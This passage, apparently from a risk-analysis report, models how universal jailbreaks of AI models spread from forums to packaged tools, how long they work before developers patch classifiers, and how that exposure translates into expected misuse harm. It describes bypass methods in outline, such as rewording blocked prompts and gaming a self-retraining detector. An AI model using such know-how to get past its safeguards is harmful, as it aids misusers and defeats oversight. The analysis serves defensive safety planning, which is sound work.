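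Developers can use the same automated search tools, and can start before release. OpenAI says it improved GPT-5.6's safeguards by covering universal jailbreaks that its own automated searches had found. Outsiders can no longer find the holes a developer closes this way, so automation may lower the publication rate if the developer searches harder than everyone else. If people working mostly by hand find no jailbreaks in a test, that is weak evidence about whether automation will raise or lower the rate, and the upper limit the test sets on the rate is out of date once a better search tool becomes public. Publishing the tool also makes new attacks harder to count, since anyone with the money and skill to run it can produce a new jailbreak when the last one stops working.

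## How a published attack reaches less skilled users

Reach (F) is the share of potential misusers who have obtained a new universal jailbreak. It is near zero on the day someone posts the jailbreak and grows as the attack spreads from people who could have built it themselves to less skilled users.

### What each step removes

The finder searches for an attack that works. A finder who wants the vulnerability fixed can report it, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that even FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, gets no guarantee that a developer will act on its findings. If the finder shares the attack with other specialists instead, they can skip the search. They may still have to adapt the attack to their own questions or to a newer version of the model, but they know how to do that.

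Once somebody posts a finished prompt on an open forum, readers can use it without adapting it. Piet and colleagues collected 76 such prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where users uploaded jailbreaks and voted on them in 2023. Each prompt had a marked blank, and users only had to fill in their question. They still need a little skill with language models, if only to work out which prompts still work.

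With a packaged tool, the buyer types in a request, and the seller's software applies an attack and passes the request to a model. If the tool runs on the seller's accounts, the seller also bears the risk of bans. When the model's developer blocks one attack, the seller can substitute another without the buyer noticing. A casual user then needs only money, a way to find the seller, and whatever skill the harmful project itself demands.

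### Three assumptions about reach

A cautious developer can assume that everyone has the attack as soon as it is public, so F jumps from 0 to 100% on day 0. This assumption can't understate how many people have a published attack. It is close to the worst case that Clymer and colleagues simulate, in which safeguards fail within a day.

Assuming a fixed delay is almost as simple. For example, nobody has the attack for the first week, and then everybody does. The weakness is that any fix within the week looks completely effective.

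An S-curve is more realistic. Reach grows slowly while few people know of the attack, then quickly as they tell others, and slowly again when few are left to tell. The usual formula is the Bass diffusion model, which marketing researchers use to forecast sales of new products:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t))/(1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Here t is the number of days since publication, and F is the share of would-be attackers who have the attack. The parameter p is the rate at which would-be attackers find the attack on their own, for example through a web search, and q measures how strongly people who already have it pass it on. Those who lack the attack obtain it at a rate of p + qF per day. With invented values of p = 0.03 and q = 0.4, that rate is 3% a day at the start, when nobody can pass the attack on yet, and 23% a day once half of the would-be attackers have it. F is 9% on day 2, 35% on day 5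 and 97% on day 14, and it grows fastest on day 6.

The table shows what the three assumptions imply for 100 would-be attackers. An attacker-day is one day on which one of them has a working attack.

| Day of the fix | Reach on the S-curve | Attacker-days, everyone at once | Attacker-days, delay of a week | Attacker-days, S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 200 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 35% | 500 | 0 | 69 |
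| 10 | 84% | 1,000 | 300 | 376 |
| 14 | 97% | 1,400 | 700 | 742 |

If everyone has the attack at once, fixing it in five days instead of ten halves the attacker-days. On the S-curve, the same improvement cuts them by 82%, because it removes the later days, when most people have the attack. A faster fix on this curve always cuts attacker-days by a larger percentage than it cuts the time to fix, because reach keeps rising for as long as the attack works.

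The gain from a faster fix is less regular when measured by how many people obtained the attack while it still worked. Fixing it in two days instead of five, which is 2.5 times as fast, cuts that number fourfold. But fixing it in 5 days instead of 14 cuts the number only in proportion, by a factor of 2.8. Which measure to use depends on the misuser's project. Someone who needs a single answer can get it in an afternoon, while someone who needs the model's help for weeks loses that help when the fix arrives.

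Reach also depends more on p at first and more on q later. Doubling p raises reach on day 2 from 9% to 16%, while doubling q raises it only to 13%. By day 5, doubling q has the larger effect, bringing reach to 69%, compared with 54% for doubling p. A developer that fixes holes within two days therefore mainly needs to know how many attackers search for attacks on their own, while a slower developer needs to know how much attackers talk to one another.

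Packaged tools don't fit the S-curve well. A seller who adds a new attack to a subscription service gives it to every subscriber on the same day, so the conservative assumption is accurate for those customers.

### How jailbreak prompts spread in 2023

The most detailed data on how jailbreaks spread come from ChatGPT's first year. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had posted between December 2022 and December 2023, nearly all on Reddit, Discord or websites that gather prompts. Of the 803 accounts that posted them, 79% shared a jailbreak only once, but 28 accounts kept refining and posting prompts for more than 100 days. The most active of these shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers.

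Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts into 131 families by similarity of wording. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families appeared in two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones appeared in seven sources, came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. They suggest that users pass on the prompts that work and drop the others. A single p and q for all attacks would therefore describe neither group well.

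The earliest family of jailbreak prompts, which Shen and colleagues call "Basic", contains the original "do anything now" prompt and its close variants. It first appeared on one Reddit forum on January 8, 2023, and variants turned up on other Reddit forums and on Discord about a month later. On average, a family reached prompt websites 23 days after it first appeared on Reddit or Discord.

That is slow compared with the invented example, in which the average would-be attacker obtains the attack after 6.7 days. If the average were 23 days, p and q would each be about 3.5 times smaller, and reach on day 14 would be 25% instead of 97%. But the 23 days measure how long a text took to appear on another kind of platform, and anyone could have found it sooner by reading Reddit or Discord directly. The platforms were also changing quickly. From September 2023, websites contributed more than 75% of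 new jailbreak prompts, and some users had begun to offer prompts packaged with models as a service.

One family of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The delay seems to have been deliberate, because Discord members explicitly asked one another not to post the prompts on public platforms, where they might be detected. This is a problem even for the conservative assumption, because if a closed group has used an attack for months, its reach is already above zero on the day of publication, and a model that starts counting then misses the earlier use.

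### How users choose among published attacks

A user who finds a list of jailbreaks still has to choose one. For their dataset, Piet and colleagues had to guess which attacks people would use on each day of 2023, so they built a simple model of this choice from archived copies of JailbreakChat. They assumed that novices pick a prompt with probability proportional to its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), because popular prompts are the easiest to find. In the model, experienced users follow trends, so they pick a prompt with probability proportional to how fast it is gaining votes.

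Suppose an old prompt has 1,000 net votes and gains 5 a day, while a new one has 100 and gains 45. Novices would choose the old prompt 91% of the time, and experienced users would choose the new one 90% of the time. Piet and colleagues gave the two groups equal weight, which here splits use almost evenly between the two prompts.

The model implies that novices lag behind experienced users. A prompt can keep its accumulated votes after the developer has fixed the hole, and novices will go on choosing it until enough users vote it down. Experienced users have moved on by then. Reach could therefore overstate how many novices have a working attack, and so how dangerous they are.

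But the model is a set of assumptions, including the equal split between the groups, and Piet and colleagues did not fit it to records of what people typed. It also can't be used to estimate p or q, because the researchers treated the day a prompt had the most net votes as the day it appeared and ignored its earlier votes. This suited their purpose of testing detectors against changing attacks, but it removes the early growth that an S-curve describes.

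### How malicious users obtain attacks now

More recent evidence suggests that the stages now happen in different places. The threat intelligence company Open Measures studied jailbreakers across several platforms, and IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* summarizes the results. People discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. They also promote them on X. The researcher, Ryan Aliapoulios, sees X as a gateway to the other platforms, but he says this is more a subjective interpretation than a finding from data.

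In one reported case, a jailbreak went from a shared tutorial to a packaged tool in at most 82 days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, someone using the name Trim posted the tutorial on a Russian-language forum on March 31, 2026. On June 21, Trim returned to sell a hacking tool built on the jailbreak and offered free access to the first 50 testers. Packaging may have taken less than 82 days, since the tool may have existed before Trim announced it. One case is weak evidence of how long packaging usually takes.

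Google's threat intelligence group reported in November 2025 that the underground trade in illicit AI tools had matured that year, with products for phishing, malware and finding software flaws. Google judged that this lowered the barrier for less sophisticated attackers with few resources. The group's February update, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes Xanthorox, a service sold as an independent model that actually relies on jailbroken commercial ones. Its customers may not know they are using a jailbreak, and a survey about jailbreak use would miss those who don't.

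Other malicious users don't need a published attack. Google also saw attackers use invented cover stories to get past the safeguards of its Gemini models. Attackers don't even need skill to jailbreak weakly protected models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* reports that an automated random search with no human guidance found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found a subscription service called Luciferus, which its seller offers as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Someone who is content with such a service won't adopt an attack on a better-protected model, so the diffusion curve for that attack won't include them.

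Many criminals may not want these tools at all. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of generative AI in the cybercrime underground, finds that a purely linear model of diffusion does not adequately explain how skeptical much of that underground appears to be. The Bass formula, though not mathematically linear, assumes that everyone eventually adopts. A simple correction is to multiply F by a ceiling. If only 60% of would-be attackers would ever take up a jailbreak, reach in the example is 21% on day 5 and levels off at 60%. Nobody has measured the ceiling, and the study reports finding no earlier systematic study of adoption across whole criminal communities.

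### Spread in the severity proposals

Two of the four axes in Anthropic's draft scale, "discoverability" and "ease of weaponization", describe how quickly a jailbreak can become a real-world problem. Discoverability relates to an attack's reach, and ease of weaponization to the effort needed to apply it.

Despite that description, neither axis is measured in units of time. Every public attack gets the full score for discoverability, so a prompt posted an hour ago would score the same as one that has circulated for a week. In the example, reach would be close to zero for the first prompt and 57% for the second.

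The four positions on the "diffusion" axis in the CNAS analysis resemble stages of spread, and timing the moves between them could give a rate, but CNAS doesn't provide those times. The scale also ends with the published prompt and has no position for a packaged tool, which is even easier to use. Anthropic's ease of weaponization criterion does account for that difference. According to Tom's Hardware, the Frontier Model Forum's newer framework grades ease of discovery and ease of deployment from zero to three, so those grades don't give a rate either.

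### Whether votes and posts measure dangerous use

There are several reasons to doubt that forum data reflects what dangerous people do, even though forums record dates and votes that could be used to estimate p and q.

Many of the posts aren't about dangerous uses. When Piet and colleagues checked 2,674 supposed jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection, they discarded 1,036 from a single website because these were role-play scenarios, often written to produce explicit stories. Only about 35% of the total were universal jailbreaks. A curve fitted to the raw counts would therefore largely describe the spread of hobby use.

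A prompt's popularity is also a poor predictor of whether it works. Shen and colleagues tested 129 prompts from the smaller families on GPT-3.5 and found that they succeeded 64% of the time on average, compared with 69% for prompts from the 11 largest families. Sixteen of the 129 succeeded more than 95% of the time. An attacker who picked an obscure prompt might succeed almost as often, and that choice would not show up in the votes.

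Engagement with posts on criminal forums may reflect how new a technique is rather than how widely it is used. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) divides posts about fraud on the dark-web forum Dread into six stages. In the stage where AI is discussed most, posts that mention it attract no more engagement than others, while in a stage where it is rarely discussed, they attract considerably more. If the same is true of jailbreaks, engagement would be highest when an attack is new and would fall as its use becomes routine, so an analyst who relied on engagement would wrongly conclude that the attack had stopped spreading.

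A lack of discussion is just as hard to interpret. In the two stages where fraudsters carry out the crime and take the money, *All the Pieces Matter!* counts only 8 events involving AI out of more than 1,000. Fraudsters may hardly use AI in those stages, or they may have no reason to discuss it. Someone planning a biological attack has even better reasons to read without voting or posting.

Logs of real conversations are more direct evidence of which jailbreaks people use. Piet and colleagues took their ordinary requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found 54 jailbreaks among roughly 19,700 prompts, or about 0.3%. They checked only prompts that had led another model to give a harmful answer, so they may have missed some. Comparing those 54 with the vote rankings from the same weeks would directly test, on a small sample, whether people use the jailbreaks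 they vote for, but it wouldn't identify which of those users, if any, meant harm.

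## How long a published attack keeps working

The exposure time (τ) begins when someone publishes an attack. To end it, the developer has to notice and reproduce the attack, then build, test and deploy a fix. Suppose noticing takes 60 hours, reproducing takes 9, building and testing together take 3, and deploying takes 48. These invented times add up to 120 hours, so τ is five days.

Building and testing a fix instantly would shorten τ by only three hours. A developer could cut τ to two days by noticing the attack within 12 hours and deploying the fix within 24. It could also end the exposure by withdrawing the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 before restoring it, but legitimate users would then lose access too.

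### Noticing and reproducing the attack

An incident at Anthropic shows that discovering a problem can take much longer than responding to it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an access path stayed open for weeks, although the company contained it within 90 minutes of discovering it. Even if "weeks" means only two, the response took less than half a percent of that time. Closing an access path is probably easier than teaching a classifier to recognize a new kind of attack, so the response to a jailbreak would take up a larger share of the time.

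In May 2025, Anthropic planned to learn of jailbreaks from its bounty program, from vendors who watch forums and black markets, and from offline monitoring, in which classifiers review conversations afterward and so can be larger and slower than those that run while the user waits. But in its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic said it had de-emphasized this monitoring because the results weren't actionable enough. That makes Anthropic more dependent on people who report what they find. More than 100 hackers a month were active in its bounty program, which by then paid up to $45,000 for a universal jailbreak. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) concludes from the company's August 2026 report that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels are.

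Many of these reports reach the developer before anyone publishes the attack. If the developer finishes the fix by then, the attack no longer works when it is published, and τ is zero. Otherwise, the developer has at least completed some of the steps.

After noticing a post, the developer has to check whether the attack works on its current system, how many dangerous questions it works on, and how good the answers are. Piet and colleagues automated a version of this check, which they call active monitoring. Their software picks out prompts that drew a harmful answer, separates the suspected jailbreak from the question, and tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful questions. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the software labels the prompt a universal jailbreak.

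Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, but it also flagged 1% of harmless prompts. A service with a million harmless requests a day would get 10,000 false alarms daily. If 0.3% of prompts were jailbreaks, the rate the researchers found in WildChat, about four in five alerts would be false. The researchers therefore suggest using the method to flag possible new attacks for human analysts rather than to retrain a classifier automatically.

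### Building, testing and deploying a fix

Anthropic reported in May 2025 that adjusting its classifiers could often resolve a vulnerability in 1 to 10 days. Creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, a small part of even a fairly quick repair, but getting it into production could add days. Anthropic said that attacks exposing a fundamental weakness might require new defenses that took weeks to months.

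The short timings come from having language models write many variations on a reported jailbreak and training the classifier on them. Anthropic tested this method on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming, which it split into an older and a newer half. Training the classifier on variations of the older half reduced the success rate of attacks in the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. Because the test used later attacks, the result shows that the classifier did more than memorize the ones it was given. But both halves came from the same red-teaming program, where people keep refining their own ideas, so the newer attacks may resemble the older ones more than attacks from outsiders would.

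A persistent attacker can still succeed when the success rate is 0.53%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 130 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 6 at a success rate of 11%. Real attempts aren't independent, and one success is far from a universal jailbreak. Still, the calculation shows why a fix works better if the developer also bans accounts that keep trying.

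The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless material. Its false positive rate on GPQA-bio, a set of advanced biology questions, rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks training on more harmless biology could correct this. Most customers rarely ask such questions, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a refusal rate of only 0.38% on production traffic for the earlier classifiers. But the people most affected are biologists, whom the developer presumably wants to keep as customers. A developer can shorten τ by skipping testing, but the classifier may then block more of biologists' harmless questions.

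Testing can take much longer than the two hours of automated evaluation. For significant changes to its classifiers, Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before deploying the new system. The fix then has to reach several platforms, because customers use the same model through Amazon's and Google's cloud services as well as Anthropic's own. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts to all three to check that they block the same content. If a fix reaches one platform a week after the other two, the attack keeps working on that platform for the extra week.

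### Old attacks and old detectors

Early evidence on how attacks expire comes from comparing dated versions of the same model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) used the same well-known jailbreak to put 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 fell only from 100% to 96%. If an attack counts as universal when it works on at least three quarters of the questions, this one was universal against GPT-4 in March but not in June.

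Two snapshots show only that the attack fell below the threshold at some point in those three months, not the exact day. Estimating a median lifetime from such incomplete records takes special methods. These models also predate the classifiers that now protect the strongest systems, so the three-month window is weak evidence of how long an attack lasts today.

Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on one month of prompts and let it flag no more than 0.1% of harmless ones. When they left the detector unchanged, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% as the attacks changed. They then retrained it every week without any new human labels, using the previous week's detector to label new prompts. In the last month, the retrained detector missed only 0.3% of jailbreaks, and monthly retraining worked as well.

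This worked because the attacks changed slowly enough for last week's detector to recognize most of this week's. It worked less well when the researchers started with only one week of labeled prompts. With 0.3% false positives allowed, monthly retraining then caught 95.6% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.5% for a detector that was never retrained. When the researchers tried to save effort by retraining on only half the data, choosing the prompts the detector was least sure about, it caught slightly fewer jailbreaks than it would have without retraining.

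When known attacks change gradually, automatic retraining removes most of the wait because nobody has to notice or reproduce the new versions. It fails against new kinds of attack, which the retrained detector mostly misses. Piet and colleagues tested two kinds of computer-generated attack that were absent from their data. Of the attacks that produced harmful answers, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14%, while active monitoring caught 51% and 79%.

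The experiment probably makes maintenance look easier than it is. Its prompts date from 2023, and about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks come from the researchers' vote-based model, not from attacks they saw people use. All of them fit in a single message, whereas an attacker can spread an attack over a conversation. The attackers also don't adapt to the detector. Someone who knew that the detector learned from its own labels could change an attack until it was labeled harmless, and the next round of training would then reinforce that error.

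### Attacks that come back

A fix may block a published prompt without blocking the method behind it. Shen and colleagues found that a November 2023 update to GPT-3.5 blocked most of the jailbreak prompts they tested, but modest rewording could get past it. The pattern continues with stronger defenses. CNAS (2026) dates a new attack method to February 2026, the month after Anthropic's researchers reported 1,700 hours of red-teaming without a complete universal jailbreak.

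Suppose that each fixed attack has a probability r of coming back in altered form, that the new form works for another τ days, and that it can come back again after the next fix. The total exposure is then

τ + rτ + r²τ + … = τ/(1 − r)

If half of all attacks come back in altered form, τ, the exposure per attack, rises from five days to ten. Counting each altered form as a new attack instead doubles λ and leaves τ at five days. Either method works, but using both would count the returns twice.

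One reason to prefer the longer τ, though, is that the next version of an attack may spread faster than a new attack. In the invented example, 35% of would-be attackers already have the original when the developer fixes it on day 5. They know where they found it and may be waiting for the next version.

A fix can also block attacks other than the one that prompted it. Anthropic observes that many of the jailbreaks it knows of exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one may also fix vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet. That would lower λ rather than shorten τ. Which effect is larger depends on how closely the fix follows the wording of the attack, and there seems to be no published figure for r.

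### From exposure time to availability

Availability (A), the share of days with a working public attack, follows from λ and τ. If every attack works for τ days, then one works today if someone published it within the last τ days. On average, λτ attacks appear in a period of that length. If they appear independently and at a steady rate, the chance that none does is e^(−λτ), so

A = 1 − e^(−λτ)

with τ in years if λ is a yearly rate. The table uses the ceiling of 17.6 attacks a year that follows from the clean red-teaming result, and the 3.5 a year that remain if finders publish only one in five.

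| Exposure time | Availability at 17.6 attacks a year | Availability at 3.5 attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 9% | 2% |
| 5 days | 21% | 5% |
| 10 days | 38% | 9% |
| 30 days | 76% | 25% |

Halving τ roughly halves availability when attacks are rare, but it helps less when they are common, because fixing one attack often leaves another working. If 17.6 attacks were published a year and each worked for five days, the model would be vulnerable for 5.7 days at a time on average, with gaps averaging 21 days.

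The formula also holds when some attacks last longer than others, provided that τ is their mean. Using the median instead can badly understate availability. If a developer fixes nine attacks out of ten in two days but needs 60 days for the tenth, the median is two days and the mean is 7.8. At 17.6 attacks a year, the mean gives an availability of 31%, while the median gives 9%. The slow repairs account for more than three quarters of the exposure. Anthropic's category of repairs that take weeks to months may therefore matter more than its typical case, even if few attacks fall into it.

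The assumption that attacks appear independently is weaker. People who see one attack succeed may try similar ideas, so attacks may appear in bursts. If the 17.6 attacks always appeared in pairs on the same day, availability with five-day fixes would be 11% instead of 21%. However, a burst could also overwhelm the people who build the fixes, which would lengthen τ and offset some of that reduction.

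### Anthropic's forecast and what happened

In May 2025, Anthropic forecast this quantity for its protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most 10% to 20% of days. It cited the difficulty of finding such attacks and its ability to notice and fix them, but the published report contains no calculation.

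The worked example gives 21% for five-day fixes and 9% for two-day fixes, close to that range. Since the inputs are invented, this doesn't confirm the forecast. The formula is more useful for working out what would have to be true for the forecast to hold. At 17.6 attacks a year, the mean exposure time would have to be 4.6 days or less to keep availability at or below 20%, and 2.2 days or less to keep it at or below 10%. If repairs took ten days, the slow end of Anthropic's rapid responses, there could be only about eight attacks a year before availability passed 20%. If they took a month, there could be fewer than three.

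Anthropic also counts fewer attacks than the example does. It uses "publicly known" to mean that someone can readily find the attack by searching the internet for terms like "jailbreak", so a prompt that circulates on a private Discord server wouldn't count. A prompt that makes the model's answers much worse wouldn't count either.

Anthropic checked the forecast in February 2026. It had not become aware of any publicly known universal jailbreak against these protections since May 2025, so by its own count availability had been zero. If Anthropic would have heard of every such attack, nine months without one puts a 95% upper bound on λ of about 3.0/0.75 = 4 a year. This is much lower than the 17.6 in the worked example, and it is based on real use of the system instead of a guess at outsiders' search hours. But the bound depends on how well the company monitors for attacks. Its vendors had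 found no universal jailbreaks in private spaces either, though Anthropic acknowledged that they might have failed to get into the right ones.

The check provides no evidence that τ is short. The forecast came true because no attack became public, so the claim that Anthropic could fix one quickly went untested. Anthropic learned of jailbreaks privately, through its bounty program and outside red-teamers, and wrote that these took longer to fix than it had hoped. It was still working on the most recent one. With four published attacks a year, a working public attack would be available 5% of the time if fixes took five days, but 28% of the time if they took a month.

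Anthropic said it would return to repair times in its next Risk Report. According to thezvi, the discussion of classifiers in the August 2026 report mostly repeats earlier ones. The disputed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in June doesn't test the forecast. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, describes it as a bypass of restrictions on cyberattacks, which the forecast didn't cover.

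The August report did reveal a different kind of gap. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors rate the model's answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. According to thezvi, the cause was a flag that marked the traffic as internal use.

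Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it would treat a period when its output classifiers were down as somewhat like one with a universal jailbreak available, but worse. It repeated in February 2026 that it expected such periods to be rare, by which time this gap was about nine months old. The gap doesn't count under the forecast's wording, because the contractors had passed a vendor's vetting and the public had no access. But the classifiers were no obstacle to those 50,000 people on any day for eleven months, while availability (A) may have been zero for everyone else. A single value of A can't describe both groups, and counting known jailbreaks would not have revealed the gap.

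### Copies that nobody can patch

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the developer can't patch their copies, so an attack on those copies never expires. Availability t years after release is then just the chance that someone has published at least one attack since:

A(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

At 17.6 attacks a year, the probability that a working attack is available for an open-weight model reaches 76% after 30 days and 99% after 90. Even at one attack a year, it reaches 63% after one year and 95% after three. Better safeguards at release can delay the first attack, but quick repair, which keeps this probability low for a hosted model, has no effect on an open-weight one.

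This calculation probably makes downloadable models look safer than they are, because it assumes that their users need a jailbreak. The developer's server-side classifiers and account bans don't apply to people who run the weights themselves, and those people can also train the model further until it stops refusing. A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, and Anthropic removed some material from its training data for this reason. But it concedes that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo the removal with further training.

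Theft could put a hosted model in the same position. Anthropic thinks a thief is unlikely to make a version without safeguards widely available, partly because the company could notice and shut it down. That argument is stronger for a website that sells access to the stolen model than for a file people share, since closing a website doesn't delete the copies people have already made.

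## From days of exposure to expected harm

In the worked example with five-day fixes, a public attack works on 21% of days. The developer can't estimate the harm from that figure alone, because someone must also use the attack in a dangerous project, and most such projects would fail even with a model's help. The uplift model that Clymer and colleagues wrote for their imaginary developer converts the time that safeguards add to an attacker's work into expected harm per year.

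### The uplift model

The model compares a world in which the developer has released the assistant with its safeguards ("post", for post-mitigation) with a world that has no such assistant ("none"). Uplift (U) is the difference in expected yearly harm (R):

U = R(post) − R(none)

The expected harm in either world is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) is the probability density of the time t that people invest in an attempt, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The integral is the average chance of success across attempts of all lengths. If half of all attempts last 30 days and succeed 1% of the time, and the other half last 90 days and succeed 3% of the time, the integral is 2%.

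Only p differs between the two worlds. Experts estimate p_none, the chance of success without the assistant, and p_pre, the chance with an assistant that has no safeguards. The model then derives p_post by shifting p_pre in time:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In this equation, r is the number of dangerous requests that the assistant has fulfilled, Q is the number a novice makes per day, and E(r) is the time the red team measures for getting past the safeguards on r requests. Fulfilling r requests takes r/Q days without safeguards and E(r) days longer with them. For example, a novice who makes three requests a day gets 65 answers in 22 days from an assistant without safeguards. If the safeguards add about a day per answer, getting those answers takes 90 days, so a novice who gives up after 60 days doesn't get them all.

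The paper's equation for R(none) has p_pre where the definitions require p_none, which looks like a misprint. Taken literally, the equation would subtract the risk of an unprotected assistant from the risk of a protected one. Uplift could then never be positive, so every assistant would pass.

The time shift can also produce a misleading result even when the equations are correct. If getting past the safeguards takes long enough, p_post falls below p_none, and the assistant appears to prevent harm. This happens because novices in the model keep struggling with the safeguards. A real novice would presumably go back to search engines and textbooks, so it is safer to use the larger of p_post and p_none.

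### The worked example

The worked example needs more invented inputs to calculate harm. Suppose novices make 10 attempts a year, each lasting 90 days. An attempt succeeds 1% of the time without the model, 1.2% with the model and intact safeguards, and 5% with the model and no safeguards. The developer's ceiling is 0.22 successes a year. Because every attempt lasts 90 days, the integral reduces to the chance of success at day 90. The ceiling is measured in successes, so D isn't needed.

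If every would-be attacker has each attack as soon as it is public, and each day of access is equally useful, then

successes per year = 0.12 + 0.38 × A

where 0.12 is the figure with intact safeguards, 0.38 is what removing them would add, and A is availability.

| Situation | Success per attempt | Successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Safeguards intact | 1.2% | 0.12 | 0.02 |
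| Public attack on 9% of days (two-day fixes) | 1.55% | 0.155 | 0.055 |
| Public attack on 21% of days (five-day fixes) | 2.0% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| No safeguards | 5% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Both repair times keep the total under the ceiling, but five-day fixes leave little room. The total reaches 0.22 when availability is 0.10/0.38, or 26%. At 17.6 attacks a year, that corresponds to a mean exposure time of 6.3 days, and ten-day repairs would bring the total to 0.27. At 3.5 attacks a year, repairs could take about 32 days. (If attacks spread along the S-curve instead of reaching everyone at once, five-day fixes give about 0.13.)

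An expert survey gives some idea of whether the invented percentages are reasonable. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts on the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% with measures against jailbreaking and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

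The experts forecast the yearly risk of an epidemic, while the example uses the chance per attempt, so only the ratios are comparable. Unprotected AI raises the risk about fourfold in the forecasts and fivefold in the example. Protective measures remove about 90% of the increase in the forecasts and 95% in the example. But the experts judged jailbreak safeguards together with DNA screening, in a scenario that also required companies to keep their models' weights private, so the safeguards alone might achieve much less.

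A developer can't take p directly from a laboratory trial either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a trial found that AI made participants five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would become only twice as likely, presumably because they thought other obstacles would remain. If losing all safeguards only doubled the example's 0.10 successes a year to 0.20, the developer would never reach its ceiling.

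### A sudden break

Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens when someone publishes an attack that the developer can't fix, which the yearly average doesn't describe. Their program starts attempts at random times and then makes the safeguards fail completely on a chosen day. The risk climbs gradually, because attempts already under way have made little progress and new ones take time to finish. With illustrative inputs, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak. The hypothetical developer has a one-month grace period, so it could restrict access in time.

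The worked example gives the developer less time. Suppose that progress is steady and that success comes only at the end of an attempt. An attempt that ends x days after the break has had 90 − x days with safeguards and x days without, for x up to 90. Successes then occur at a yearly rate of

0.12 + 0.38 × x/90

The rate reaches 0.22 after 90 × 0.10/0.38, or about 24 days, and levels off at 0.50 after 90 days. A developer that took the full month of the grace period would therefore be about a week late. The rate would reach 0.22 after about 30 days if the attack spread along the S-curve, and after 31 days if everyone had the attack at once but the chance of success grew with the square of the time invested, as it might if later work builds on earlier work. The grace period is about right or slightly too long in this example, whereas it left two months to spare in the simulation. The result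 depends on the inputs, and neither set of inputs describes a real model.

The paper's pseudo-code for the simulation appears to double-count progress made before the jailbreak. For an attempt under way, the program calculates how many days with an unprotected assistant would have produced the chance of success built up so far, then continues along the unprotected curve from that point. The result already includes the earlier progress, but the last line adds it again.

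In the worked example, an attempt that is 45 days old when the jailbreak appears has a 0.6% chance of having succeeded so far, the same chance it would have reached in 10.8 days with an unprotected assistant. After another 45 days, it has had the equivalent of 55.8 unprotected days, and its chance is 3.1%. The printed version gives 3.7%. It also doubles the chance from 0.6% to 1.2% at the moment the jailbreak appears, before anyone has used it. This error would make the example's total jump to 0.24 and cross the ceiling on the first day.

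The error overstates risk after a break, so it is at least on the cautious side. If the program that produced the three-month figure has the same error, correcting it would give a later crossing.

### Extra attempts

The simulation assumes that a published jailbreak changes neither the number of attempts nor their timing. But news of a working attack might encourage people who had thought the project hopeless to try. With five-day fixes, each attempt in the example has a 2% chance of success, so one extra attempt per year would raise the total from 0.20 to the ceiling of 0.22. Uplift would rise by the full 0.02 because the newcomer would not have tried without the model, so the number of attempts, a, would differ between the two worlds.

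Two other models allow for this. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) represents extra AI-enabled attempts as a fraction q of the existing number and gives them their own success rate. It estimates $67.9 billion in AI-enabled harm for a publicly available model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, compared with its benchmark of $1 billion. The estimate depends heavily on how much harm attackers already do, so the paper tests baselines from $100 billion to $1,000 billion a year.

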